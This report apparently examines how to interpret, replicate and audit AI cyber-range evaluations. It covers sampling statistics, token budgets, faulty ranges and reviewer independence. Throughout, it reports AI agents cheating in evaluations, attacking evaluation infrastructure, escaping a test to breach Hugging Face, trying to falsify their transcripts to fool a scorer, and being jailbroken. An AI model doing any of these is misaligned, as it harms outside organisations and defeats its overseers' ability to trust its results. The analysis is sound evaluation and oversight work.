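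Under this rule, a model that succeeds in only one run in ten still has an 81% chance of passing a scenario over sixteen runs, and one that succeeds in one run in twenty has a 56% chance. The rule is sensible for finding out whether a dangerous ability exists at all, since a determined attacker can try repeatedly. But it is a poor measure of reliability, and a model with a weak ability may pass or fail by chance. On a scenario about evading a firewall, GPT-5.3-Codex passed, the newer GPT-5.4 failed and GPT-5.5 passed. GPT-5.4 may have been worse at this, or it may have failed all sixteen runs by chance.

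The same card includes a result from an outside evaluator, Irregular, which found that GPT-5.5 solved 7 of 11 CyScenarioBench challenges but had an average success rate of 26%. A reader who sees only one of these figures should look for the number of attempts behind it.

### Conditions that a count leaves out

The interval around a score covers only random variation within one set-up. When a tester keeps the set-up secret, the reader faces further uncertainties that no formula includes.

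A tester may have tried several scenarios and reported only the successes. If it runs a model on ten ranges, and each carries a 5% chance that a shortcut or scoring fault produces a spurious completion, the chance of at least one spurious completion is 40%. AISI did better in April, when it reported the failure on Cooling Tower alongside the success. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, AISI has since built a series of harder ranges, the hardest being Zero Energy. A reader who knows only the Zero Energy result can't tell how the models did on the others.

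Two scores may not be comparable if their token budgets are unknown. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* finds that newer models generally gain more from large token budgets, so a test with a small budget can hide progress between generations. The paper recommends reporting performance as a curve over budgets and comparing models at equal ones. AISI's chart for The Last Ones does this, but a bare report that a model "completed the range" leaves out the budget.

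A score measured with a model's safeguards off, like the scores on Zero Energy, does not describe the public version of the model, but a score measured with them on may understate what an attacker could do. The Decoder reports that AISI needed six hours to develop a jailbreak, a way of getting past safeguards, that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged for GPT-5.5. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but AISI couldn't verify the final version. The reader needs to know whether a score measures what the model can do or what a customer can make it do.

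Although Zero Energy was "hardened" and had software that watched individual machines for attacks, it had no security team. According to Help Net Security, AISI also switched off a Windows feature that isolates stored credentials, because it did not work well in the simulated environment. This may have helped the agent, whose goal was to recover an administrator's password hash, a scrambled form of the password. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against taking the result as evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

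Adding defenders makes a test more realistic but its score harder to interpret. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, a report for the research organisation RAND, argue that assessments probably need people who can detect and counter an attack. They also note that such tests are much more expensive and that the result depends on the defenders' skill. If a secret test is described only as "against active defenders", readers can't tell whether the AI faced an expert team or a single administrator.

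Testers can easily overlook hints because they may not think of them as hints. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* reuses data from The Last Ones, where AISI told the models whether they had completed the task, but not how far they had got. This feedback is a small advantage on a range, because a real intruder would often know when an attack had worked. It matters more on a puzzle with a hidden string, because the agent can discard wrong guesses and carry on.

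A shortcut may not show in the score. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra completed Zero Energy in 12 of 12 runs. The exact confidence interval for that count is 74–100%, much narrower than any from The Last Ones. But because of the misconfigured router, the count measures attacks by an intruder who is already partly inside the network. More runs would have narrowed the interval without revealing the mistake. In the next version, AISI plans to test starting positions both outside and inside the network.

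GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and an infrastructure problem cut short a twelfth. Excluding that run is reasonable because the fault was unrelated to the model. Counting it as a failure would lower the bottom of the confidence interval for the success rate from 72% to 62%. The difference is small here, but a tester that discards runs without reporting them can improve a score considerably.

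### How often agents break the rules

Transcripts matter most when agents cheat, and AISI has measured how often they try. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, defines cheating as reaching the goal by an unintended shortcut that is outside the task's scope or against its rules. Like CAISI's definition, this one does not require an intention to deceive.

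As CAISI had done, AISI used an AI model to review the transcripts. Staff tested the model on examples of cheating that people had found, to estimate how much it missed. Because the model still misses some cases, AISI treats the results as lower bounds.

All five models in the analysis tried to cheat in some runs. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. AISI found no clear link between a model's capability and how much it cheated, and suspects that the details of each model's training matter more. Agents searched the internet for solutions, probed the evaluation software for the answer, and attacked systems other than the target, including the machine they were running on. Some tried several methods in one run.

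In one case AISI had misconfigured a task so that nobody could solve it. The agent tried to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure by writing code and running it on an outside internet service, which set off a security alert. No information leaked, but AISI writes that the attempt could have worked against less secure infrastructure. If it had, the scoring software might have recorded a success on a task with no legitimate solution, and a reader who saw only the score would have had no reason to doubt it.

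Asking the agent afterwards is not an adequate check. Models did not consistently admit to cheating, and in less than half of cases they described what they had done as wrong. AISI thinks some of them may have misunderstood the rules. The reasoning models write while they work was not enough either. It often left out the forbidden action, and in some cases a model considered whether the action would be cheating and went ahead. AISI did not have full access to this reasoning for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, so an outsider with complete transcripts might still lack part of the record.

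The share of successes that are false may differ from the 14.1% rate of attempted cheating, because many attempts fail and a tester can throw out the ones that work. AISI states that it manually reviews transcripts for all its published capability evaluations and that, as far as it knows, no model successfully cheated in the results it reports. This statement fills a gap in the April post on Mythos Preview, but it is still AISI's own assurance, and its reviewers may have missed some cheating.

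The way a tester scores cheating can greatly change a result. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at about 11 hours when it counted runs with cheating as failures, its standard practice. The estimate was 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, when it discarded those runs, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR published all three estimates and said that it was especially uncertain about this measurement. A tester that published only one of them, without the scoring rule, could have made the same model look ordinary or exceptional.

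### Faults that later checks find in trusted tests

Even when agents behave, the test may be wrong. Two well-known benchmarks outside cybersecurity had many faults that went unnoticed until somebody looked for them.

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems, most of which its maintainer, Epoch AI, keeps private to avoid contamination. In June 2026, Epoch published a corrected version, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Laboratories had been citing scores on the uncorrected set for more than a year. Keeping the problems private had limited how many people could spot a mistake.

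SWE-bench Verified, the test of real software bugs on which o3 looked up fixes, is public, and people had already screened its tasks for quality. OpenAI audited 138 of them in February 2026 and found that at least 59.4% had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. That rate doesn't represent the full set, because OpenAI chose tasks that models often failed, where faults are most likely. If the other 362 of the 500 tasks were all sound, about 16% of the set would be faulty.

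These rates don't transfer directly to cyber ranges. The faults that OpenAI counted reject correct answers and so make models look worse, whereas the main worry about "completed the range" is that the success is spurious. Ranges are probably more reliable in one respect, because checking that an agent holds a planted string is much simpler than deciding whether a software fix is correct.

In another respect, ranges are more fragile than benchmarks. A benchmark with hundreds of tasks can contain dozens of faulty ones and still rank models roughly correctly. A range is a single task, so one open router or blank password affects every run. The 42% figure is a share of problems, so it doesn't give the chance that a range report's main conclusion is wrong. Nobody has audited enough ranges to estimate that chance.

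AISI's disclosures show that the chance is not negligible. In 2026 it reported a misconfigured task that nobody could solve, faulty prompts in the runs behind its July incident, and the open router in Zero Energy. AISI probably looks harder for mistakes than many testers and is more willing to admit them, so a tester that reports no faults may not have fewer.

### How far a report should change a belief

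Bayes' theorem is a way to combine these doubts. As an invented example, suppose that 30 of 100 models can complete a certain kind of range by legitimate means, so the prior probability that any one of them is capable is 0.3. A tester examines all 100 and reports a completion for 90% of the capable ones, or 27 models.

Shortcuts, leaked answers or faulty scoring can also lead the tester to report a completion for an incapable model. If this happens for 10% of the 70 incapable models, there are 7 false reports. Of the 34 models with a reported completion, 27 are capable, so the probability that such a model is capable is 27/34, or 0.79. If the false-report rate is 40%, there are 28 false reports, and the probability falls to 27/55, or 0.49. The same headline therefore makes the claim probable at the lower rate but leaves the odds close to even at the higher one.

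Checking lowers the false-report rate. If people read the transcripts and catch three out of four spurious completions, the 28 false reports become 7 and the probability rises from 0.49 to 0.79. Extra runs don't lower the rate. If every agent at Tarn Freight, the invented haulage firm, gets into the database through the same blank password, a hundred successes are no better evidence of skill than three.

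Checks can also reject real successes. Stricter rules might cut the share of capable models that the tester reports from 90% to 80% while false reports stay at 10%. If so, the probability that a reported model is capable falls only slightly, to 24/31, or 0.77, so a tester can be strict with little loss.

Secrecy does not itself make reports false. A careful agency that publishes nothing may have a lower false-report rate than a careless company that publishes everything. But outsiders can't tell how careful a tester is, so they have to assume a rate somewhere in between. If the tester said who read the transcripts, how many they read and what they threw out, outsiders could assume a lower rate.

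The prior also matters. Mythos Preview had already completed The Last Ones by the time GPT-5.5 did, so a reader might have started with a prior of 0.7. The report would then raise the probability to 0.84, even with a false-report rate of 40%. A claim that a small, old model had completed the same range would start much lower. From a prior of 0.05, even a false-report rate of 10% would raise the probability only to 0.32, and it would be sensible to wait for more evidence.

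All this depends on stating the claim precisely. The claim that Mythos Preview can complete a 32-step attack on an undefended network it has already entered may deserve a high probability, but the report is much weaker evidence that Mythos Preview can break into companies.

### Reading a failure

Reports that a model did not complete a range need the same treatment. Zero successes in ten runs are consistent with any true success rate up to 31%. On the Cooling Tower range, Mythos Preview failed in the ordinary office systems in April, so its failure didn't show that AI couldn't attack industrial control systems. The newer checkpoint completed the range in May.

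A model can fail a task just because its token budget is too small. AISI caps its shorter cyber tasks at 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time. Six of these tasks would take a human expert eight hours or more. In the May post, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six on every attempt under the cap and was less reliable on the sixth. When AISI removed the cap, the model solved the sixth on every attempt too.

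Refusals, crashed servers and tasks with no solution also lower scores, and each needs a different correction. A model that refused to attack may be dangerous once someone removes its safeguards. If a server crashed, the run contains almost no evidence about the model. An unsolvable task makes every model look equally harmless, and readers may not notice the problem because they expect every model to fail on a hard range.

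A model could also fail on purpose. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, looked for this in GPT-5.5 and found that it scored 99.6% on one test even when it had an incentive to score below 50%. This is reassuring, but OpenAI's system card reports that in 52% of those samples the model expressed at least moderate suspicion that it was being tested, so it might behave differently without that suspicion.

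In the invented example, a good test misses 3 of the 30 capable models and correctly fails 63 of the 70 incapable ones, so only 5% of the models that fail are capable. If the token budget is so small that half of the capable models run out, 15 of them fail, and the share rises to 19%. If a government then relied on failures to clear models, about one in five of the models it cleared would be dangerous.

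A secret threshold also makes it hard for the public to interpret a result. The real rule for when a model becomes "covered" under Executive Order 14409 is classified, but suppose, as a guess, that a model must complete at least 3 of 10 runs. By chance, a model with a true success rate of 30% would fall short 38% of the time, and one with a rate of 20% would reach the threshold 32% of the time. The public would learn at most whether each model met the threshold. A developer whose model had narrowly missed could truthfully advertise that it had not met the government's threshold, and customers could not distinguish that model from one that never got past the first machine.

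## Repeating the finding on another range

A reader who has only a score can do little more than trust it less in case the test was faulty. With a model and a network, the reader can also test the claim on a different range. That takes more work, but it doesn't need the original tester's permission, and it can expose a mistake in the first range that distorts every run on it.

### Turning a score into a claim that others can test

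The result "3 of 10 on The Last Ones" is about one network, so nobody else can test it as it stands. A second laboratory first has to restate it in general terms. Going by AISI's April post, the claim would be that Mythos Preview can sometimes take over a small corporate network that has no active defenders, a task that would take a professional about 20 hours. The model would start inside the network and use up to 100 million tokens. The second laboratory can build a network that fits this description without seeing AISI's.

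No substitute range matches the original in every respect, so it helps to know which conditions change scores most. In *RangeFactory*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured two of them. They kept the attack route the same and added machines around it, raising the number visible to the agent from about 7 to about 50. The success rate of their best model, Kimi K3, fell from 60.8% to 50.2%.

The information in the prompt made a much larger difference. Kimi K3 completed 15.4% of the ranges when given only an entry address and an objective, and 20.1% when also given a map of the network. The rate rose to 55.7% when the prompt also named the services and their known vulnerabilities and supplied any passwords needed. The second laboratory should therefore put matching the prompt ahead of matching the exact number of machines, at least for networks of this size. AISI's April post is little help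 because it doesn't paraphrase the prompt.

Before the first run, the laboratory should write down what counts as success, how many runs it will make, the token budget, and how it will treat refusals and crashes. It should also state which result would count against the original claim, because a team that decides this afterwards can explain away almost any result. Jiang and colleagues count refusals as failures, while *AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) excludes them. Both rules are defensible, but a model that refuses half the time scores twice as high when refusals are excluded.

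Difficulty is the hardest condition to match. The laboratory can time a few professionals on its own network and compare their times with the original human baseline. It can also run an older model that the original tester has already reported on. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, averaged 16 of the 32 steps on The Last Ones. If it also gets about halfway through the substitute, the two ranges are probably of similar difficulty for AI agents. If it finishes every time, the substitute is too easy, and a success by Mythos Preview would show very little.

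### A worked replication

In the invented example, Ostrey Power's laboratory reported that a model opened a circuit breaker in 2 of 10 runs. The replica had about 40 machines and antivirus software but no human defenders, and the two engineers estimated that a professional would need 15 hours. Suppose a university team tries to check this result in early 2027, and the developer lends it the same model version with safeguards off.

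The team invents a power company of similar size and installs controllers from a different manufacturer in the substation. It gives the agent the published starting point, tools, rules and token budget. Two engineers who did not build the network take 13 and 18 hours to open the breaker, so the difficulty seems about right for people. The team commits in advance to 20 runs and the laboratory's definition of success.

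The agent reaches the substation in 9 of the 20 runs but never opens the breaker. Before treating this as a refutation, the team checks whether chance could explain it. If the true success rate were 20%, all 20 runs would fail only about 1% of the time. But the laboratory's 2 successes in 10 runs also fit a true rate of 3%, at which more than half of sets of 20 runs would contain no success. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.10 for the difference between the two counts, so chance remains a reasonable explanation.

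The team then looks at where the runs stopped. In the laboratory's test, only two runs reached the substation, and both opened the breaker. In the university's test, nine reached it and none opened the breaker. If the two substations were equally hard to attack, a split this uneven would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. The team chose this comparison after seeing the data, so it should treat the figure as a lead and not as proof. Still, the result suggests that the controllers differed and that the office networks were not the problem.

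The controllers did differ. Both of the laboratory's successes relied on an unpatched flaw in its controller software, and the laboratory is keeping the flaw secret until June 2027. Neither team made a mistake, but the public claim was too broad because it left out this condition, which the laboratory had good reason to withhold. Once the laboratory publishes its notice of the flaw, the university can install the affected software and make another 20 runs. Until then, the university can report that the model reached the substation on both ranges, and that opening the breaker may depend on the controller.

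If the replication had succeeded, with the agent opening the university's breaker in 5 of 20 runs, that would be good evidence that the agent's ability extends beyond one network. But it would not establish a general success rate of 20% or 25%, because the rate depends on the network as well as the model.

### Open ranges

Until recently, researchers repeating a finding had few networks to choose from. *AEGIS* (January 2026) needed a network with many machines for its evaluation. The only suitable benchmark it found was MHBench, the set of networks by Singer and colleagues, which was not public at the time. *AEGIS* instead used part of a large defence exercise, with 11 servers, 30 Windows workstations and five network appliances.

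Hacking puzzles are more plentiful than ranges, but they are a poor substitute. *Autonomous Adversary* (2026) cites evidence from another benchmark, CAIBench, that performance on isolated tasks does not reliably predict success in a complete attack. Jiang and colleagues found a similar gap within single runs. Depending on the model, 24.5% to 47% of the runs that broke into the first machine failed to complete the route.

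Liu and colleagues, at Fudan University, released eight ranges in June 2026 with 156 internal machines, most of them decoys that play no part in the attack. Some ranges include antivirus software or honeypots, which are fake services meant to attract intruders. In others, an AI agent acts as a defender and responds to noisy scans and repeated failed logins. Researchers can therefore use these ranges to test whether a result from an undefended range holds against some defenses.

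Jiang and colleagues, mostly at Peking University, built ranges automatically. Their AI agents first attack known vulnerabilities one at a time and record what each attack requires and what it gives the attacker. Software then links three compatible vulnerabilities into a route and places them in a network. A flaw that only lets an attacker read files, for example, cannot lead to one that requires running commands. An agent with instructions for each attack then tries the complete route, and the team keeps the range only if the agent succeeds. Of 1,840 candidates, 1,148 passed. Building a candidate and testing it for the first time took 16 minutes on average.

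This speed could reduce the need for secrecy, because a tester that can generate a new network for every test loses less when an old solution leaks. But the method favours routes that an AI agent can already complete. DeepSeek-V4-Pro checked the ranges, and Kimi K3 completed 12 of the 150 rejected ranges it retried. The routes are also much simpler than AISI's, with three machines to compromise in a fixed order.

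### Commercial, developer and government ranges

A laboratory can hire a range instead of building one. SpecterOps' *Enterprise-Scale Cyber Ranges for AI Evaluations* advertises dozens of ready-made scenarios with known solutions, as well as custom ones, and the company hosts them. Irregular offers simulated networks as part of a private library that several leading AI developers use. It writes most of the challenges itself to keep them out of training data. If the contract doesn't allow the laboratory to publish the scoring rule and an outline of the network, the replication will be as hard to check as the original.

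Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* reports that companies, including the security company Wiz and the testing company Vals AI, are also developing newer tests. In it, David Slater of Armadin, which sells AI-run attack testing, calls public benchmarks "totally saturated" and says his company's agents surpassed all of them within four weeks. Scores on the two open sets were well below the maximum when Liu, Jiang and their colleagues ran them, but newer models may score much closer to it.

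One developer, Meta, has published enough detail for anyone to rebuild its two-machine range, but the range is too small to check a claim about an AI moving through a network.

Government ranges are harder to borrow, but their operators can still publish how the ranges work. *Assembling a Cyber Range to Evaluate Artificial Intelligence / Machine Learning* (2022) describes one at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. The designers made its tests repeatable so that they could later compare new security tools with old ones. They planned two national government contests around it. One tested security tools on 100,000 malicious and harmless files. The other tested whether intrusion detectors could spot multi-step attacks of varying stealth amid heavy business traffic.

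Oak Ridge was testing defensive tools, so its results can't confirm a score for an AI attacker. Its work is still a useful precedent, because the designers could publish their method and the general content of the tests without handing over the range. The NSA could do the same for its classified benchmark by describing how it repeats a test and what kinds of attack the benchmark includes.

### Whether other ranges rank the models as AISI does

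In AISI's May 2026 results, Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3. Claude Opus 4.6 had not completed the range in AISI's April results. The two open sets allow only a limited comparison with this ranking. Booz Allen, a consulting firm and US government contractor, introduced a third source, the Cyber Weapon Index, in September in *The Offensive Frontier* (2026).

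| | Liu and colleagues | Jiang and colleagues | Booz Allen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks | 8 ranges with 156 internal machines in total | 287 attack routes, each in networks of four sizes | Defended corporate network, with and without stolen credentials |
| Limit per attempt | 500 steps or two hours | 300 turns or one hour | Not stated |
| Attempts per model | 3 on each range | 1 on each range at each level of information | Repeated; number not stated |
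| Score | Share of targets taken over | Share of routes completed | Stages reached, averaged with a score for finding software flaws |
| Overlap with AISI's range posts | GPT-5.5 | None | A Mythos model and a cyber version of GPT-5.5 |

On Liu and colleagues' ranges, GPT-5.5 gained control of 31.7% of the targets on average, and the next-best model, Claude Opus 4.7, gained control of 15.0%. This fits AISI's results, in which GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in some runs and Opus 4.6 in none. The support is weak, though, because the Opus versions differ. Liu and colleagues also excluded 12 attempts in which Opus refused, possibly half of its total, and ran each model in its own developer's software, which may explain part of the gap.

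Booz Allen also places Mythos first. On the half of its index that measures intrusions, Mythos scored 86 and the cyber version of GPT-5.5 scored 45. Jiang and colleagues tested none of the models in AISI's range posts, so their results neither support nor contradict AISI's ranking.

Booz Allen tested three of the same models as Jiang and colleagues, so the two sets of results show how well a ranking carries over from one range to another. Jiang and colleagues had Kimi K3 first with 55.7%, followed by GLM-5.2 with 41.2% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro with 36.2%. On Booz Allen's intrusion score, GLM-5.2 led with 47, followed by Kimi K3 with 38 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro with 34. Jiang and colleagues used so many ranges that chance can't explain Kimi K3's lead in their test. The reversal may come from chance in Booz Allen's runs or from a real difference between the networks. Mythos has a large lead over GPT-5.5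 on both AISI's and Booz Allen's ranges, but the order of closely matched models can easily change.

Outsiders can also pool results from existing tests. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks and concluded that Mythos Preview was a major advance in writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw). This makes AISI's result more believable. But most of these benchmarks cover only one part of an intrusion, so they can't confirm that the model can complete a whole range.

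### The Booz Allen index and the effect of attack software

For its main ranking, Booz Allen gave each of 18 models an attacking machine, where the model entered commands one at a time without supporting software. Booz Allen scored the models on network traffic, security logs and other records of their actions, not on their own claims. Mythos scored 80 overall, and Grok-4.5 came second with 49.

Booz Allen then connected a Claude Sonnet model to an attack harness, software that gives a model tools and memory and helps it recover from errors. With the harness, the model "rivaled" Mythos. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking* identifies the model as Sonnet 5, which had placed 15th with a score of 13, and reports that the harness closed a 67-point gap.

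The evidence doesn't fully support that figure. Booz Allen published no score for Sonnet with the harness, and half of the index measures finding flaws in software, where Sonnet 5 had scored zero. It also reported the effect for only one model, so nobody knows how all 18 would rank with a harness. But it is believable that the harness helped, since Singer and colleagues saw a similar jump on their networks.

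A second laboratory may get a different result from the first only because it uses different attack software. It can check this by running the model on its own range with its own software and then with software built to the first laboratory's design. If the model succeeds only with the first laboratory's design, the software explains the disagreement.

The starting position can also mislead readers. Booz Allen states that only one model can carry out a complete attack, but also that four gained full control of the network. Both statements can be true if the other three needed the stolen credentials, since only Mythos succeeded from outside without any. A headline that a model "took over the network" could describe a test with or without those credentials.

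Booz Allen has a commercial interest in alarming results. The Next Web points out that the company released the index alongside Vellox Labs Guile, a product for disrupting autonomous attacks. Booz Allen also claims that its counter-AI methods reduced attackers' success by more than 95%, a figure nobody has independently verified. The scores could still be right, but this commercial interest is a good reason to want a replication by someone who sells no defences. The published method, however, is too general for anyone to rebuild the network.

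The ranking also changes quickly. By its update of 28 October, Booz Allen (2026) had expanded the index to 30 models, and Claude Opus 5 had taken first place. A replication that takes six months may confirm a claim about a model that is no longer among the leaders.

### Restricted models and shared contractors

In the same update, Booz Allen reports that Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 refused to attack when the firm had no privileged account or the developer didn't offer one. Most outsiders have the same problem because they can't get access to models with lowered safeguards, as AISI does.

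An outsider can still test the public version. If it completes a comparable range despite its safeguards, the original claim becomes more believable. But if the model refuses or a filter stops it, the outsider learns almost nothing about its underlying ability.

Alternatively, the outsider can build the range and ask the developer or AISI to run the restricted model on it. The outsider would set the scoring beforehand, keep the solution private and receive the transcripts afterwards. They could first check the range with a model that anyone can run on their own computer without permission, such as GLM-5.3-Flash.

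Independence is a separate problem, because SpecterOps helped design and build AISI's ranges. SpecterOps calls its own ranges neutral and independently operated, which may be true with respect to AI developers. But if a laboratory hired SpecterOps to check AISI's result, it would get a different network whose designers might make the same assumptions about which weaknesses a company has and how an attacker would find them.

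Irregular's testing environment shows how a single fault can affect several clients. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their models had reached the real internet during tests there, although the prompts stated that the models had no access. Both companies blame a misconfiguration, and each describes a case where a fictional target's name matched a real website. OpenAI also says Irregular told it of related incidents with other developers' models in the same environment. Anyone comparing the developers' results might have mistaken them for independent confirmation, even though the tests shared a fault.

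A more convincing replication would use a range from another builder, different vulnerabilities and separate scoring software. Public vulnerability collections make this harder. Jiang and colleagues used two of them, and a second team that used the same collections would share any errors in them. The models may also have seen the same published attacks in training.

### What real intrusions confirm

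Real intrusions don't raise doubts about whether a range is realistic. In July 2026, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into part of the company's production infrastructure and gained access to some internal datasets and several credentials. The agents came from an OpenAI test. According to IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), they had chained several vulnerabilities to escape the test and compromise Hugging Face's systems.

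The breach confirms that AI agents can carry out a long attack on a working company whose staff can detect it. AISI's spring tests could not show this because its ranges had no defenders. The breach does not show that agents can stay hidden, since Hugging Face detected the intrusion.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes less sophisticated attacks. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 broke into a real company with the same name as the fictional target, and obtained credentials and access to several hundred rows of production data. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, including a security company's scanner. It then used credentials from the scanner to get further into that company. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

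Anthropic says the models used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, so these cases support the claim that agents can break into poorly protected systems without human help. They also suggest that a range without alarms is sometimes realistic, because the two organisations Anthropic reached had not noticed the activity. But they are weak evidence of what ordinary customers could do, because the models ran without the usual deployment safeguards, which Anthropic says would have blocked the behaviour.

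These incidents cannot validate a success rate such as 3 in 10. Anthropic found six runs with unauthorised access among the 141,006 it reviewed, or about 1 in 23,500. That total includes every reviewed run in which Claude could have reached the internet, whether or not it tried to attack anything there, so the figure is not a success rate. The internal model's one break-in among 9,000 scanned targets also does not mean that 8,999 attacks failed, since scanning a system is not the same as attacking it.

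The Hugging Face breach has no usable total of separate attempts either, because the agents shared exploits and coordinated their work to produce a joint result. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* identifies the main model as an internal research prototype that the company never intended to release, so outsiders can't run it on a range to measure how often it succeeds alone.

Public incidents also overrepresent successful attacks, because companies investigate and disclose break-ins, while most failed attempts leave nothing to report. An agent that can choose among thousands of systems will tend to get into the weakest, whereas a range presents the same network every time.

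Real intrusions still help readers set a prior probability for the claims in a range report. Opus 4.7 has broken into a real company, so a claim that it completed a small, undefended range should have a high prior. Anthropic's cases involved easy targets, so they should raise the prior less for a claim about a hardened network. If the only precedent is the Hugging Face breach, in which many agents worked together, the prior should also rise less for a claim about a single agent.

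## Letting selected outsiders inspect the original

In the Ostrey Power example, the university team did 20 runs on its own network and could still only guess why the laboratory's result did not hold there. An auditor with access to the laboratory's ten transcripts would have found the answer by reading the two from successful runs, because both runs exploited the unpatched controller flaw. An audit can settle questions that a replication leaves open, but it requires giving someone access to the secret material, and the process can go wrong at every step, from choosing the reviewers to editing their report.

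### Choosing and clearing the reviewers

Reviewers need enough skill to recognise a fault in a range, and they should have nothing to lose by reporting one. A tester that investigates itself fails the second condition. When OpenAI's models reached the real internet during tests at Irregular in July 2026, OpenAI relied on Irregular's own investigation to describe the damage. The investigation found no impact beyond the affected website's data. This may well be correct, but Irregular built the environment that failed and could lose clients by reporting more serious damage.

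Reviewers who can come only by invitation have a conflict of interest even if nobody pays them. In August 2026, two METR staff and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, examined how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that they took no fee, though they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for their analysis. METR's work also depends on good relations with AI companies, and the reviewers knew that their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after the next incident. They write that this affected their judgement calls in drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions.

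Reviewers of a classified range need a security clearance and a "need to know", which the agency that holds the secret normally decides. That agency can turn away a critic or delay access until the result is out of date. Many people with clearances work for the government or its contractors, so a strict conflict-of-interest rule may leave few candidates. A congressional committee could reduce the problem by choosing the reviewers itself.

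### What reviewers need to see

An auditor needs every transcript, including those from runs the tester discarded. If the tester picks the transcripts, the auditor may see only what the tester already knows about.

The Hugging Face review nearly had this fault. Wijk and colleagues planned to spend two days at OpenAI, and at first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out the gaps, OpenAI invited them back and supplied 1,196 transcripts from a search for any agent that had used the main message board, where the agents coordinated the attack. In total, they spent six days there over three visits and reviewed about 1,300 transcripts.

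They also tested whether this larger set was complete by drawing 100 messages at random from the board and looking in the transcripts for the action that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. A range auditor can similarly pick 100 commands from the attacked machines' own logs and look for each in the transcripts. If the tester had held back whole runs, some commands would have no match.

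A complete transcript can still be inaccurate. The Hugging Face agents believed that a scorer would read their transcripts, so they looked for ways to falsify them. In about 7% of the transcripts, the log sometimes showed a different command from the one the machine had run. The reviewers found only small tests of the technique, but they could not rule out better-hidden cases.

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so Wijk and colleagues had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol read most of the material. The agents made mistakes that the reviewers took some time to catch, and they often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, and the reviewers could not rule out that it had misled them. Using another company's model would have removed that worry, but it would have required OpenAI to let a competitor's model read its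 transcripts.

Even with these limits, the review revealed serious faults in the test that nobody could have found from the scores. The agents were attempting ExploitGym, a benchmark in which they must break into software through a specified flaw and retrieve a flag. Its makers estimate that 30–40% of the targets cannot be exploited in the intended way. The agents also worked out the formula that generates the flags, which let them calculate flags without breaking into anything. OpenAI's set-up did not check how an agent had obtained a flag, so a calculated one would have earned full marks.

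### How many transcripts to read

An auditor who can't read everything can read a random sample. AISI's July incident, in which agents took unapproved actions in 10 of 122 runs, provides real numbers for an example. AISI used software and experts to review all 122 runs. Suppose an outside auditor had time to read only 20 and would recognise every faulty run among them.

The auditor leaves 102 transcripts unread, so any one faulty run has a 102/122 chance of being among them. If it is, the next faulty run has a 101/121 chance of being there too, and so on for all ten:

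102/122 × 101/121 × … × 93/113 ≈ 0.15

The auditor would therefore find none of the faulty runs about 15% of the time. Reading 40 transcripts reduces this chance to about 1.6%. The table shows how it changes when faults are rarer.

| Faulty runs among 122 | 20 read | 40 read | 80 read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15% | 1.6% | Under 0.01% |
| 3 | 58% | 30% | 4% |
| 1 | 84% | 67% | 34% |

Sampling usually catches common faults but often misses rare ones. A rare fault can matter a lot, because a headline about a model's ability may rest on a single success. The auditor should therefore read every successful run and sample only the failures. For Mythos Preview's April result on The Last Ones, that means reading the three successful transcripts in full and a few of the seven failures.

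The auditor, rather than the tester, also has to choose the sample. Nine of AISI's ten faulty runs were among the 43 by Mythos 5, so a tester that offered 20 transcripts from the other models would have revealed at most one. A random sample of 20 of Mythos 5's runs would have had only about a 0.1% chance of missing all nine, which is a good reason to sample each model separately.

Careless reading undoes much of the benefit of a larger sample. If the auditor notices only half of the faults in the transcripts, they have about a 16% chance of missing all ten faulty runs after reading 40 transcripts, which is no better than if they had read 20 perfectly.

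### Who controls the published conclusion

An audit helps the public only if the reviewers can publish their conclusions. Wijk and colleagues were free to describe the general scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. Their private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so the reviewers paraphrased some of the others. They state at the top of the report that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where noted. Other audits should include the same kind of statement, because it lets readers judge whether the redactions changed the message.

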